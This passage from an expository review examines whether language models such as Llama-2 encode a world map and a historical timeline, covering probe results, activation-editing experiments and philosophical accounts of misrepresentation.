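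Negative scores are unsurprising here, because R² compares the probe with the average position of the held-out places, which were not in its training data. Leaving out the Americas moves the average longitude of the remaining places far to the east, away from every American town. Always guessing the average position of the training places would therefore also score below zero. Using approximate average positions for the continents, I estimate about −0.3 for latitude and −0.65 for longitude. Llama-2-7B scores slightly better than that for latitude and about the same for longitude.

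For American places, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude is 152 degrees. A typical American place on the list is around 90 degrees west, so the probe appears to put these places near 60 degrees east, close to the average longitude of the other continents. The probe has learned almost nothing from those continents about where the Americas are.

The language models did better with time. When Barenholtz left out one of his five historical periods at a time, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for article vectors. Guessing the training average would score between −0.4 and −0.5, so all four transfer some information to the missing period. Article vectors tie with Llama-2-7B on a random split but fall well behind it when a period is left out, although they cover fewer people. This is some evidence that Llama-2-7B arranges periods in a way that article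 associations don't.

The probe can roughly estimate death years in a missing period that falls between periods it was trained on, but it does much worse when the missing period is the earliest or latest. For the three middle periods, Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years, compared with 337 years for people who died after 1814 and 509 for those who died before 1151.

The time axis that Feuerstein and colleagues built from news articles had a similar limit. In preliminary tests, some of the chronological order in such embeddings remained after the researchers masked years, events and people's names, so it doesn't seem to depend only on explicit dates.

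### Why a probe can fail on an unseen continent

A model could have a perfect map and still fail Barenholtz's continent test. If a probe recovers positions by adding up sine waves, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* proves for word vectors, the proportions in which it adds them may give correct positions over one range but not outside it.

Suppose a model stores every longitude $\theta$ exactly, as a point on a circle with coordinates $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. A researcher fits a probe to places spread evenly between 45 degrees west and 45 degrees east. The best linear formula is

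$$\hat\theta = 60.9^\circ \times \sin\theta$$

Within that range, the probe's error is always less than two degrees. But at 150 degrees east, near Sydney, it gives about 30 degrees east, near the longitude of Cairo, even though the model's representation is exact.

The failure on unseen continents is therefore compatible with the model having either a map or only labels. If this reply is right, a probe should also do better when it has training examples on both sides of the gap, as Barenholtz found for the middle periods of history. The small increase in error that Gurnee and Tegmark found for held-out centuries is also consistent with this reply.

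The results for countries are harder to reconcile with a smooth map. If the map were smooth, a probe trained without French examples should still place France fairly well, because France has neighbours in most directions. Yet the average error for held-out countries more than doubles. That average includes islands and countries at the edge of the map, where a probe could fail even if the map were smooth. Separate scores for countries with neighbours on all sides would be more informative.

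Researchers could also score whether a probe places held-out towns correctly relative to one another. A probe that places all of France 10 degrees too far east can still put Lille north of Marseille. If the model had only a label for France, the probe would have no basis for that order.

### Removing the country labels

Barenholtz's strongest evidence against the country-label hypothesis came from removing country information from the activations. He coded each place's country as a list of zeros with a single 1, used regression to predict the activations from this code, and subtracted the prediction. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the place activations. He then fitted a new probe to what remained. He repeated the procedure for the historical figures, removing century instead of country.

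The table gives latitude and longitude for places. For one of the last two rows, he also removed the structure that GloVe could predict beyond country or century. For the other, he also removed the same amount of variance, but in random directions.

| Activations | Llama-2-7B: R² for places | Llama-2-7B: within-country correlation | Pythia-2.8B: within-country correlation | Llama-2-7B: within-century correlation |
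|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Label removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Label and GloVe structure removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Label and random directions removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.13 |

R² falls almost to zero, so nearly all of the original accuracy depended on country, but the correlation within countries rises. The two results are consistent because only 4 per cent of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for 30 per cent of that share, or about 1 per cent of the total, which matches the remaining R² of 0.01.

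The correlation probably rises because the original probe's weights mainly separate countries from one another, which removes most of the possible error. Those weights can misplace towns within a country with little effect on the overall score. Once the country information is removed, the new probe can reduce its error only by using differences between towns in the same country.

Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B therefore contain information about where places lie within their countries, and an ordinary world probe misses much of it. A model with only independent country labels would score 0. But state and province labels could explain the result, especially since some of the names include a state. Distinguishing these labels from a continuous map would require removing state and province as well, then testing whether any order remains.

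GloVe's structure accounts for part of the order within countries, and the 95 per cent intervals for this effect exclude zero. But GloVe's structure accounts for less than half of the variance that the refitted probe explains, so Llama-2-7B has within-country information that a linear formula can't get from GloVe. There is little order within centuries, and removing GloVe's structure eliminates most of it. The evidence that the model has something finer than labels is therefore much weaker for time than for places.

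### Whether word vectors contain a map

Another possible reply to Barenholtz is that static vectors themselves contain a map. If so, a language model could perform only as well as they do and still have a map. Their equal performance would show that a map can form without processing names in context.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives this reply some support. In its Wikipedia word vectors for US states, the leading components vary slowly across the country, and this pattern is clearer when the vectors have fewer dimensions. The border test in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* also gives some support. A small neural network trained on pairs of Word2Vec vectors predicted whether two countries share a border with 85 per cent accuracy, against about 50 per cent with shuffled answers. Independent labels wouldn't contain this information.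 But if the same countries appeared in other pairs during training, the network could have learned from the answers which ones belong together. A stricter test would exclude from training every pair that includes a given country.

GloVe's correlations within countries are no higher than 0.07, which is evidence against a detailed map in word vectors. But an ordinary world probe also missed much of the order within countries in Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz reports results from refitting without country labels for the two language models but not for GloVe, so the comparison is incomplete. The same test on GloVe would show whether word vectors also contain order that the ordinary probe misses.

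He measured how much of the geographic information decodable from language models overlaps with static vectors. He predicted Llama-2-7B's activations from the static vectors and removed the predictable part, which made up a third or less of the variance. R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the type of static vector. Removing the same share of variance in random directions barely changed R². Most of the information the probe uses therefore overlaps with word associations. But the activations and the static vectors both contain country labels, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether they also share a map.

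### Spatial patterns in individual features

Looking at parts of an activation separately avoids fitting a probe to coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states. For each number in the activations of three layers, they asked whether neighbouring places had similar values. Their measure was Moran's I:

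$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}\;\frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for place $i$, $n$ is the number of places, and $v_{ij}$ is positive for neighbours and zero for other pairs. $I$ is close to 0 when neighbours are no more alike than chance predicts, and it rises as they become more similar. Across the three layers, 1,841 of 12,288 values had a statistically significant $I$ of at least 0.3. One of these values rose gradually from northern to southern Italy, but it was also high in New York State and Northern Ireland.

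To separate such mixtures, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features from a large set, most of which are zero for any given input. One feature was high throughout southern Italy and low elsewhere on their maps. Another picked out large cities such as New York, London and Milan. A third was high around both Venice and Liverpool, so the method didn't separate every mixture.

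Of the 32,768 features, 99.53 per cent were zero for every place name. Only about 154 were ever active, and 67 of those, more than two-fifths, had a clear spatial pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues instead compare the 67 with all 32,768 features, and take the low share as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse.

The prompts limit what we can conclude from these patterns. Each included the Italian province, the US state or the UK country after the place name, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Neighbouring towns often shared a province name, which would make their activations similar even if the model knew nothing about the towns. No prompt mentioned southern Italy, so the southern Italy feature does group provinces into a larger region. This supports labels at several scales, or a hierarchical mesh, more than continuous coordinates.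 A better test of a finer map would use town names alone and compare towns within one province.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents, and plots the group's response to 3,552 cities. But the prompts for the plot state each city's country and continent, so the arrangement of cities in the plot may reflect those labels.

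### Tests that would separate places from their associations

Barenholtz acknowledges several limits to his work. He used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six lists, and his largest model was Llama-2-7B, so larger models might generalize better to unseen continents. His method of separating word associations from other information is linear. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so it probably understates how much associations can achieve. None of his experiments tests whether a model uses the information that a probe reads.

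He recommends that researchers run static embeddings on the same items as any language model they probe. They should report how much better the model does and whether it is better at sorting items into groups, ordering them within groups, or both. He also suggests testing items whose names and associations point to the wrong place or date.

Stanley, the capital of the Falkland Islands, would be a good test case. It is English-speaking and has many British institutions, but it is about 12,700 km from London. A researcher could leave the Falklands out of the probe's training data, then test the probe on Stanley and other remote towns with strong ties to a distant country. If the probe relies mainly on cultural associations, it should place Stanley closer to Britain than it really is. If it reads a map that includes the South Atlantic, it should place Stanley near southern Argentina, despite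 their different languages and institutions.

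## Testing whether the model uses the map, errors included

A probe can read a town's position accurately from an activation even if the model never uses that position. Later layers could instead produce an answer from remembered phrases. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their main results can't rule this out. Whether the model uses the position also affects what, if anything, the position represents.

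One test is to change a town's position inside the model and see whether the model's answers change to match. Another is to compare the unaltered model's wrong answers with the errors in the recovered map. If the map puts Perth too far west, for example, a model that uses the map should overestimate the distance from Perth to Sydney. The two tests can give different results, because a model might use a town's position while the errors in the recovered map come from the probe.

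### Time neurons and space neurons

The small network in each layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which reads the activation through one list of weights and writes to it through another. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. One of these, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B), has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

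They then gave the model prompts that named a famous work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and repeated this for a range of values. For a song, a film and a book, changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade.

This shows that the neuron affects dates, but the test is limited. It covers only three works, the prompt restricts the answer to the twentieth century, and the results are graphs, with no average effect reported. The nine neurons used for comparison are simply numbers 0 to 8 in the same layer, and they may change the activation much less. The neuron could also make certain digits more likely after "19" without changing where the model places the work in time. Asking the model which of two works came out first would avoid this problem, since the answer contains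 no digits.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set single neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token) rose most. For the space neuron L20.7573, all ten passages were about climate, and most of the correct tokens were codes for tropical climates. In the passage with the largest increase, 2.107, the correct token became about eight times less likely. For a second space neuron, the correct word was "Europe" in five of the ten passages. For L19.3610, only two of the correct tokens were digits in dates, and the other eight came from titles and names.

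These lists suggest that the neurons help the model recall facts that depend on region or period. But a neuron that only marks tropical places would produce the same list of climate codes as one that encodes latitude. The ten worst cases also don't show how much the neuron matters on average, and there is no comparison with other neurons.

### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

*More than Correlation* changed the positions of cities directly. It started with a probe that predicts coordinates from an activation, then adjusted the activation in small steps to reduce the probe's error:

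$$a_{t+1} = a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error for the city and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Reversing the sign moves the city away from its true position.

*More than Correlation* trained a separate classifier to predict each city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo or DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in masked words. With GPT-Neo, moving cities towards their true positions in an earlier layer improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random noise had no effect. When the researchers moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not enough to change the predicted country. Because the classifier is not part of the language model, the experiment shows that changes in position carry through to the last layer, but not that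 the model uses them in its own answers.

A second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and the edit changed the activation of the last token of the city's name in layer 12. After 80 steps away from the true position, accuracy fell by 0.50, to almost zero. After 80 steps towards it, accuracy rose by only 0.0018.

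The two edits probably differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the true position removes a fixed share of the remaining error, while each step away adds the same share. If the share is 5 per cent, 80 steps towards the true position reduce a 500 km error to 8 km, but 80 steps away increase it to about 25,000 km, more than halfway round the Earth. An edit that large could disrupt the model regardless of what the probe's direction encodes, and the experiment has no random control.

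The small improvement is more informative about errors. *More than Correlation* suggests that GPT-Neo was already close to its best possible performance. But if accuracy was almost zero after falling by 0.50, the model had been naming the wrong country about half the time. Moving the cities to their correct positions fixed almost none of these mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes did not come from the positions. The edit may also have been too limited, because it changed one token in one layer and left the district's name untouched.

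*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects to judging GPT-Neo's success in such experiments by whether its answers are true, because the model was trained only to predict text. For a distorted map, it is also more useful to record where an answer moves than whether it becomes correct.

### Shifting birth years and other quantities

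Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, measured how answers change as an edit gets stronger. They asked Llama-2 models for numerical facts about well-known people and places, such as birth years and longitudes. They then predicted the models' own answers, true or not, from their activations using partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions in which activations vary together with a target. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions were enough to predict the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91.

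They then pushed the activations of 100 new people or places along one of these directions, using 80 different strengths. The edit covered five layers and up to four tokens around the name. They measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a stronger push always gives a larger number.

In Llama-2-13B, the correlation was 0.84 for year of birth and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. How well a probe can read a property is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit can control it. Elevation was the hardest of the six main properties to read, with an R² of 0.43, but among the easiest to control. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79 but was the hardest to control, perhaps partly because it jumps from 180 to −180.

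A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether answers move by the right amount. The model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. Pushing one way along the leading direction raised the answer in steps to 1941, while pushing the other way lowered it to 1882, then moved it to 1619, back to 1888 and then to 1815. For the German town of Zittau, the stated population went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

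The edits also changed answers about other properties. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in Llama-2-7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in Llama-2-13B. Some side effects make sense, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model has directions that represent larger or smaller numbers in general. An edit along such a direction would change a date without showing that the model has a timeline.

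In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B questions whose answers are not numbers, such as whether one person was born before another. They then edited the activation at the end of the second person's name. For years of birth and death, this reversed the answer more often than an edit in a random direction did. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers. They found a similar pattern for years of birth in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

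For latitude, the edit worked only slightly better than a random one. With the best prompt, the model gave the right latitude, to the whole degree, for 72 per cent of places. But when it compared two places whose latitudes it could state correctly, it identified the one farther north only 56 per cent of the time. The model can evidently state a latitude without using it well in a comparison. The evidence that models use positions is therefore stronger for time than for places.

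### Interventions since 2025

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) edited a different property, the arrangement of objects described in a prompt. The edits worked in 74.3 per cent of 600 cases, including every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 per cent of cases for "behind". An average over both coordinates of a map could likewise hide a failure in one of them.

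*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same edit can have opposite effects in different contexts. The edit was meant to make a model more likely to answer yes, but on one set of questions about chakras, its effect after a long conversation was the reverse of its effect in an empty prompt. An edit to a city's position therefore needs testing with several prompts.

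*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that controls which language a model writes in, compares each edit with random edits of the same length. The same control would have helped with the large edits to GPT-Neo. But a random direction is a weak control, since most directions in an activation have little effect. A stricter control would use a direction that encodes another property of the same towns, such as population.

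None of these three studies moves cities on a world map or people on a historical timeline, so the direct evidence still comes mainly from models released by 2024.

### Land or water

A map drawn from a model's answers could show the same distortions as one recovered with a probe. In an informal experiment posted online in August 2025, a forum user asked a wide range of models whether points on a grid were on land or water. A grid with points two degrees apart needs about 16,200 questions. If $\ell_L$ and $\ell_W$ are the log-probabilities a model gives to the two answers, the map's value at a point is

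$$P(\text{land}) = \frac{e^{\ell_L}}{e^{\ell_L}+e^{\ell_W}}$$

For models that don't reveal these probabilities, the maps mostly use the share of "land" in four sampled answers.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, smooth blobs of land appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are. Larger models produced recognizable coastlines. Memorized coordinates of individual cities should show up as isolated dots of land, so the smooth shapes suggest that small models treat nearby coordinates alike. Even some large models made systematic errors. Australia was far too big in the map from Qwen2.5-72B. Many models separated New Zealand from its surroundings but merged Madagascar with Africa, and most had trouble with the Indian Ocean.

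These errors don't obviously match the ones that probes find, which are large in Oceania, South Asia and South America. But the two methods test different abilities. A probe estimates coordinates from a place's name, while these questions give coordinates and no name. Someone could draw a good world map from memory and still not know whether 15° south, 75° east is in the sea. A model could also answer from tables of coordinates in its training text without connecting them to anything it knows about Madagascar. One Qwen2.5 map had a cross running through the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, which must come from how the model handles numbers.

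### The outline of France

Decoupes and Guille instead gave models the names of France's 1,000 most populous towns, asked for their coordinates, and drew the country's outline by connecting the stated positions of towns near the border. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest average error, 87 km, and its outline looks like France. The outline from the first version of Mistral-7B is badly distorted, mostly because the model handles negative longitudes poorly.

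Leaving the minus sign off a longitude reflects a town across the Greenwich meridian, so the error grows with the town's distance from the meridian. Bordeaux moves about 90 km east, while Brest, near the western tip of Brittany, moves about 660 km and ends up in Champagne. If a probe on the same model put Brest in the west, the model would have the right information and make the mistake when writing the number. Decoupes and Guille also fitted probes for the same 1,000 towns, but they reported the probes' errors separately from the errors in the answers.

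Their software for reading the answers could also add errors that were in neither the model's answer nor any map inside it. With models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, unusual characters sometimes made the software drop the decimals from coordinates. For French latitudes, this moves a town south by up to 111 km.

### Regional gaps in routes

Route reconstruction is a more practical test. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* hid part of a recorded journey and asked models to fill it in. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 did up to 50 per cent worse in Africa than in North America.

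This resembles the regional pattern in activations, but it is weak evidence that the two are connected. The prompt described the local roads, so a model could find a route without any knowledge of the region. Without this description, GPT-4.1's score dropped from 58.7 to 39.9. On a separate set of journeys, joining the two ends of the gap with a straight line scored 45.4. The main score also counts a point as correct only if it lies within 10 m of the route, while world probes typically miss by hundreds of kilometres. The mix of journeys also matters. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, where most of the journeys were hikes in Bhutan.

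### A street map that does not exist

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) shows most clearly that a probe can find the right position while the model behaves as if it had a faulty map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on simulated taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "east" and "north". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations in the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

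All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection, out of 4,580, in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated an intersection as the same place regardless of how the taxi got there. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The researchers also simulated detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones chosen at random. The table shows the results as proportions, where 1 is perfect.

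| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations allowed | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes almost always reached its destination when there were no detours. With a 10 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks did much better with detours, probably because its training data included many more ways of reaching each corner. Even so, it often allowed different continuations from the same corner depending on how the route had reached it.

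Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes that each network produced. They fixed the intersections in their true positions and added false streets only when they could not explain a route otherwise. The map from the random-walk network still had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain these streets, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

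The result shows that probing can give accurate results even when a network behaves in ways that no accurate map could explain. It doesn't show that Llama-2 has an incoherent world map, because these networks learned only from directions. But a model's answers may not fit together into a single map, and any comparison of maps has to allow for that.

### Comparing the errors place by place

None of these studies checks, place by place, whether a model's answers err in the same direction as its recovered map. Heinzerling and Inui leave open the similar question of whether a model gives the wrong answer about which of two people was born first when their positions along the year-of-birth direction are in the wrong order.

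The closest evidence suggests that many errors in a recovered timeline don't appear in the model's answers. Before fitting their probes, El-Shangiti and colleagues removed people whose dates the model got wrong. The best R² values were still only somewhat above 0.8, and an R² of 0.8 leaves errors 45 per cent as large as those from always guessing the average. The probes therefore misplaced many people whose dates the model could state exactly. Probes limited to fewer restrictions than these, which used only five directions, might have done better, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the model itself makes the errors found in a recovered timeline.

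The same may be true of places. Mistral-Small-24B's stated coordinates for French towns are off by 87 km on average, while half of Barenholtz's test places were more than 758 km off on the map recovered from Llama-2-7B. The models and places differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. If one model showed a similar gap, most of the errors in its recovered map could not come from the information it uses to answer.

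### Designing the missing experiment

A proper test would use an open model that answers geographical questions reasonably well, and an equal number of uniquely named places from each country. The researcher would ask for distances and compass directions between pairs of places instead of coordinates, to avoid errors from missing minus signs, and then find the positions that best fit all the answers. If the model puts A 300 km from B, B 300 km from C, and A 1,000 km from C, no arrangement fits. If such contradictions are common, as the results from Manhattan suggest they might be, the answers don't form a map that can be compared with the recovered one.

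If the answers do fit together, each place has two error arrows. One, $e_i$, runs from its true position to its position on the recovered map, after allowing for shrinkage. The other, $g_i$, runs from its true position to the one implied by the answers. Their agreement is

$$m = \frac{\sum_i e_i\cdot g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the arrows always point the same way with lengths in a constant ratio, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The probe has to be fitted to true coordinates, because a probe fitted to the model's answers, as Heinzerling and Inui's probes were, would learn the errors in those answers and inflate the score.

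Some agreement is likely even if the model never uses the map. If the probe and the model's answers both rely only on a town's country, both will place the town too near the country's centre. Subtracting the average arrow for each country doesn't remove this effect, because the arrows point inwards from every side and largely cancel in the average. A better control is to compare the recovered map with the answers of a second model that is about equally accurate. If the map from Llama matches Llama's answers no better than it matches Qwen's, the agreement reflects mistakes that any model of similar accuracy would make.

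A low score can also mislead, because noise in either set of arrows lowers it. The researcher can estimate the noise by repeating each measurement with different training places and differently worded questions. If the repeated measurements correlate at 0.5 for the recovered map and 0.8 for the answers, even a perfect underlying match would give a score of only about $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}=0.63$.

The researcher would then correct the misplaced towns inside the model. For a single coordinate with true value $y_i$, the smallest change to the activation $a_i$ that makes the probe's guess correct is

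$$a_i' = a_i + \frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the model relies on a town's position in its internal map, correcting an error in that position should improve its wrong answers about the town. Introducing the same error for a correctly placed town should make the model's answers about that town worse in the same way. The answers should change by the right amount as well as in the right direction. For example, shifting a town 300 km east should increase its stated distance from a town due west by about 300 km and leave its stated population unchanged.

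The edit should cover every token in the name and several early or middle layers, since edits in late layers had little effect in Llama-3-8B. It also needs the controls described earlier: random edits of equal length, edits to another property, and several prompts.

Concluding that the model uses a wrong map requires two results. The errors in the map should match those in the answers more closely than another model's errors do, and correcting a town's position should correct what the model says about it. If the errors match but correcting the positions has no effect, the errors probably have a common cause, such as skewed text. If editing the positions changes the answers but the original errors don't match, the model uses position, and the distortions in the recovered map probably come from the probe.

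The same experiment is easier to run on historical figures, because a date is a single number. But it would need obscure people, since a model makes too few mistakes about famous ones to compare with the timeline.

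## Deciding whether a distortion is misrepresentation

A model could use a distorted map without being wrong about anything. Sailors have steered by Mercator's map for centuries, although it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is 14 times larger. We can call a map wrong only if it is a map of something, there is a rule for reading it, and a system relies on it. Philosophers worked out these conditions mainly for animals and people. They disagree about the details, so a distortion in a language model can be an error under one theory but not another.

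### Error as a missed target

Many theories of representation struggle to explain error. If a mental symbol stands for whatever causes it, a cow symbol that horses sometimes trigger would mean "cow or horse", and it could never be wrong about a horse. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts from error instead. He treats it as a mismatch between a representation's *content*, which is what it specifies, and its *target*, which is what the system needs to represent at the time.

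His example is a chess program considering a series of moves. It needs to represent the board as it would stand after those moves, but it builds a grid for a different position, a stalemate, so it rejects the moves. The grid describes that other position perfectly. It is an error only because that step requires the position after the moves, so the function of the step determines the target. The content has to be independent of the target, or the two could never differ.

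A researcher who fits a probe to true coordinates chooses to measure the probe's predictions against the Earth. But whether the model's activations are supposed to represent the Earth depends on what they do in the model, not on the researcher's choice.

*More about Error*, another chapter of the book, treats accuracy as a matter of degree and distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. Placing Alice Springs 500 km from its true position is harmless for working out which country it is in, but serious for someone deciding how much petrol to carry.

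### Maps and detectors

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) explain that for a system to rely on a map, similarity between the map and its target must help cause the system's successes, and a lack of similarity must help cause its failures. Their main example is the rat, which has brain cells that fire at particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. If an experimenter changed the connections between these cells to match a familiar maze less well, the rat should get worse at finding food there, roughly in proportion to the change. Rebuilding the maze to match the altered connections should restore its success, because success depends on the match between map and maze and not on the map's shape alone.

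A thermostat works differently. Its metal strip bends as the temperature changes, so the strip's shapes form an ordered series, as temperatures do. But the thermostat doesn't depend on that order. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34, the thermostat would still work as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call such a mechanism a detector.

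If a language model had only country labels, they would be detectors in this sense. The label for Norway would make "Oslo" and "krone" more likely whether or not it lay near the label for Sweden. This makes experiments that move cities inside a model harder to interpret, because pushing Tokyo's activation far enough towards a label for Argentina would change the model's answers even if the model had no map. To show that the arrangement of places matters, an experiment has to change relations between them, such as distances, and produce matching changes in the model's answers about those relations.

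*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, by Iwan Williams, describes evidence that models can be sensitive to relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick identified a vector that a model adds when it gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activation for China or Somalia pushed the model towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu", although the edit had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The geographical equivalent would be a vector that moves any town 500 km east in the model's answers. Heinzerling and Inui came closest with their directions for longitude, but they didn't test whether the answers moved by a consistent distance.

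### The projection argument

Mercator's map puts a place with latitude $\varphi$ at the height

$$u = \ln\tan\left(45^\circ + \frac{\varphi}{2}\right)$$

The Mercator projection enlarges lengths about 3.2 times and areas about 10 times at 72 degrees north, near the middle of Greenland. Anyone who knows the formula can reverse it and recover the true latitude, so the distortion doesn't misrepresent Greenland. Readers get its size wrong when they measure areas as if the scale were the same everywhere.

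The same reasoning applies inside a model. Let $g$ be the rule that turns a true position $x$ into a position in the model's activations, $h$ the rule by which later layers read that position, and $p$ the probe's rule. Then

$$\text{recovered error} = p(g(x)) - x, \qquad \text{model's error} = h(g(x)) - x$$

A recovered map shows only the first of these. If $h$ differs from $p$, the recovered map can be distorted where the model makes no error, or accurate where the model makes one.

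Suppose a model stores a year $y$ as $u = \ln(1 + (2025-y)/10)$. On this scale, 2005 and 2015 are about 17 times as far apart as 1615 and 1625. If later layers reverse the logarithm, they recover all four years exactly, but if they treat the scale as linear and take the gap between 2005 and 2015 as a decade, they place 1615 at about 1940.

Even with the right rule, a logarithmic timeline is less precise about the distant past. A disturbance of 0.02 in $u$ moves 2015 by about five months and 1615 by more than eight years. The model's early dates should therefore be less reliable, but they shouldn't all be off in the same direction.

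A researcher can use this to find out which rule a model follows. A push along the timeline might change the stated year from 2015 to 2013. The same push should then change 1615 to 1573 if later layers treat the scale as logarithmic, or to 1613 if they treat it as linear.

The projection argument works only if the rule for reading the map is the one that the model's later layers actually follow. The rule should also work for places that the researcher didn't use to find it. If researchers could choose any rule, every map that gives each place its own position would count as accurate, because some rule would unscramble it. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. The argument can justify stretched distances, but if two towns have exactly the same position in the activations, no rule can recover from that position which is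 farther north.

Structure alone also leaves some questions open, since reversing north and south on a map keeps every distance the same. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) accepts that structure may not be enough to determine what would make a representation true, but suggests combining it with other requirements. One possibility is that a few parts of the structure must be linked to the world. The paper describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a model that had connected one direction word to a simple grid could work out the others from how the words are related.

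The projection argument also assumes that content depends partly on how the system uses a representation. Cummins rejects this because he thinks error is possible only if content is independent of use. On his theory, later layers that get the right dates from a squeezed timeline may be succeeding despite an inaccurate representation.

### Text or the world as the target

Williams uses a model's training to identify its task, following a theory that the philosopher Nicholas Shea set out in 2018. In Shea's theory, a system succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that made its behaviour persist through evolution, survival or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were mostly flies, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

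A basic language model learns by predicting the next token, so it succeeds by matching the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answered "Warsaw" would then be wrong about the capital but would still correctly predict what people write.

If the target is text, a squeezed antiquity may be correct. Writers mention recent years far more often than distant ones, and 1615 and 1625 may appear among much the same words. Suppose that mentions of a year fall off in proportion to $1/(c+t)$, where $t$ is the number of years before the present and $c$ is a constant. If a model gives each period space in proportion to how often writers mention it, the position of a year is the running total

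$$\int_0^t \frac{ds}{c+s} = \ln\left(1+\frac{t}{c}\right)$$

which is a logarithmic timeline. A model with limited room for dates could do well by spacing the past like this.

But a useful representation need not be accurate. *More about Error* gives the example of a field mouse that has to recognise hawks. A fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks is less accurate than a slow, careful one, but it may keep the mouse alive for longer. Evidence that the squeezed timeline helps with prediction is therefore not enough to establish that the timeline's target is text. That also requires evidence that the timeline represents how words go together, and that its spacing matches the word statistics.

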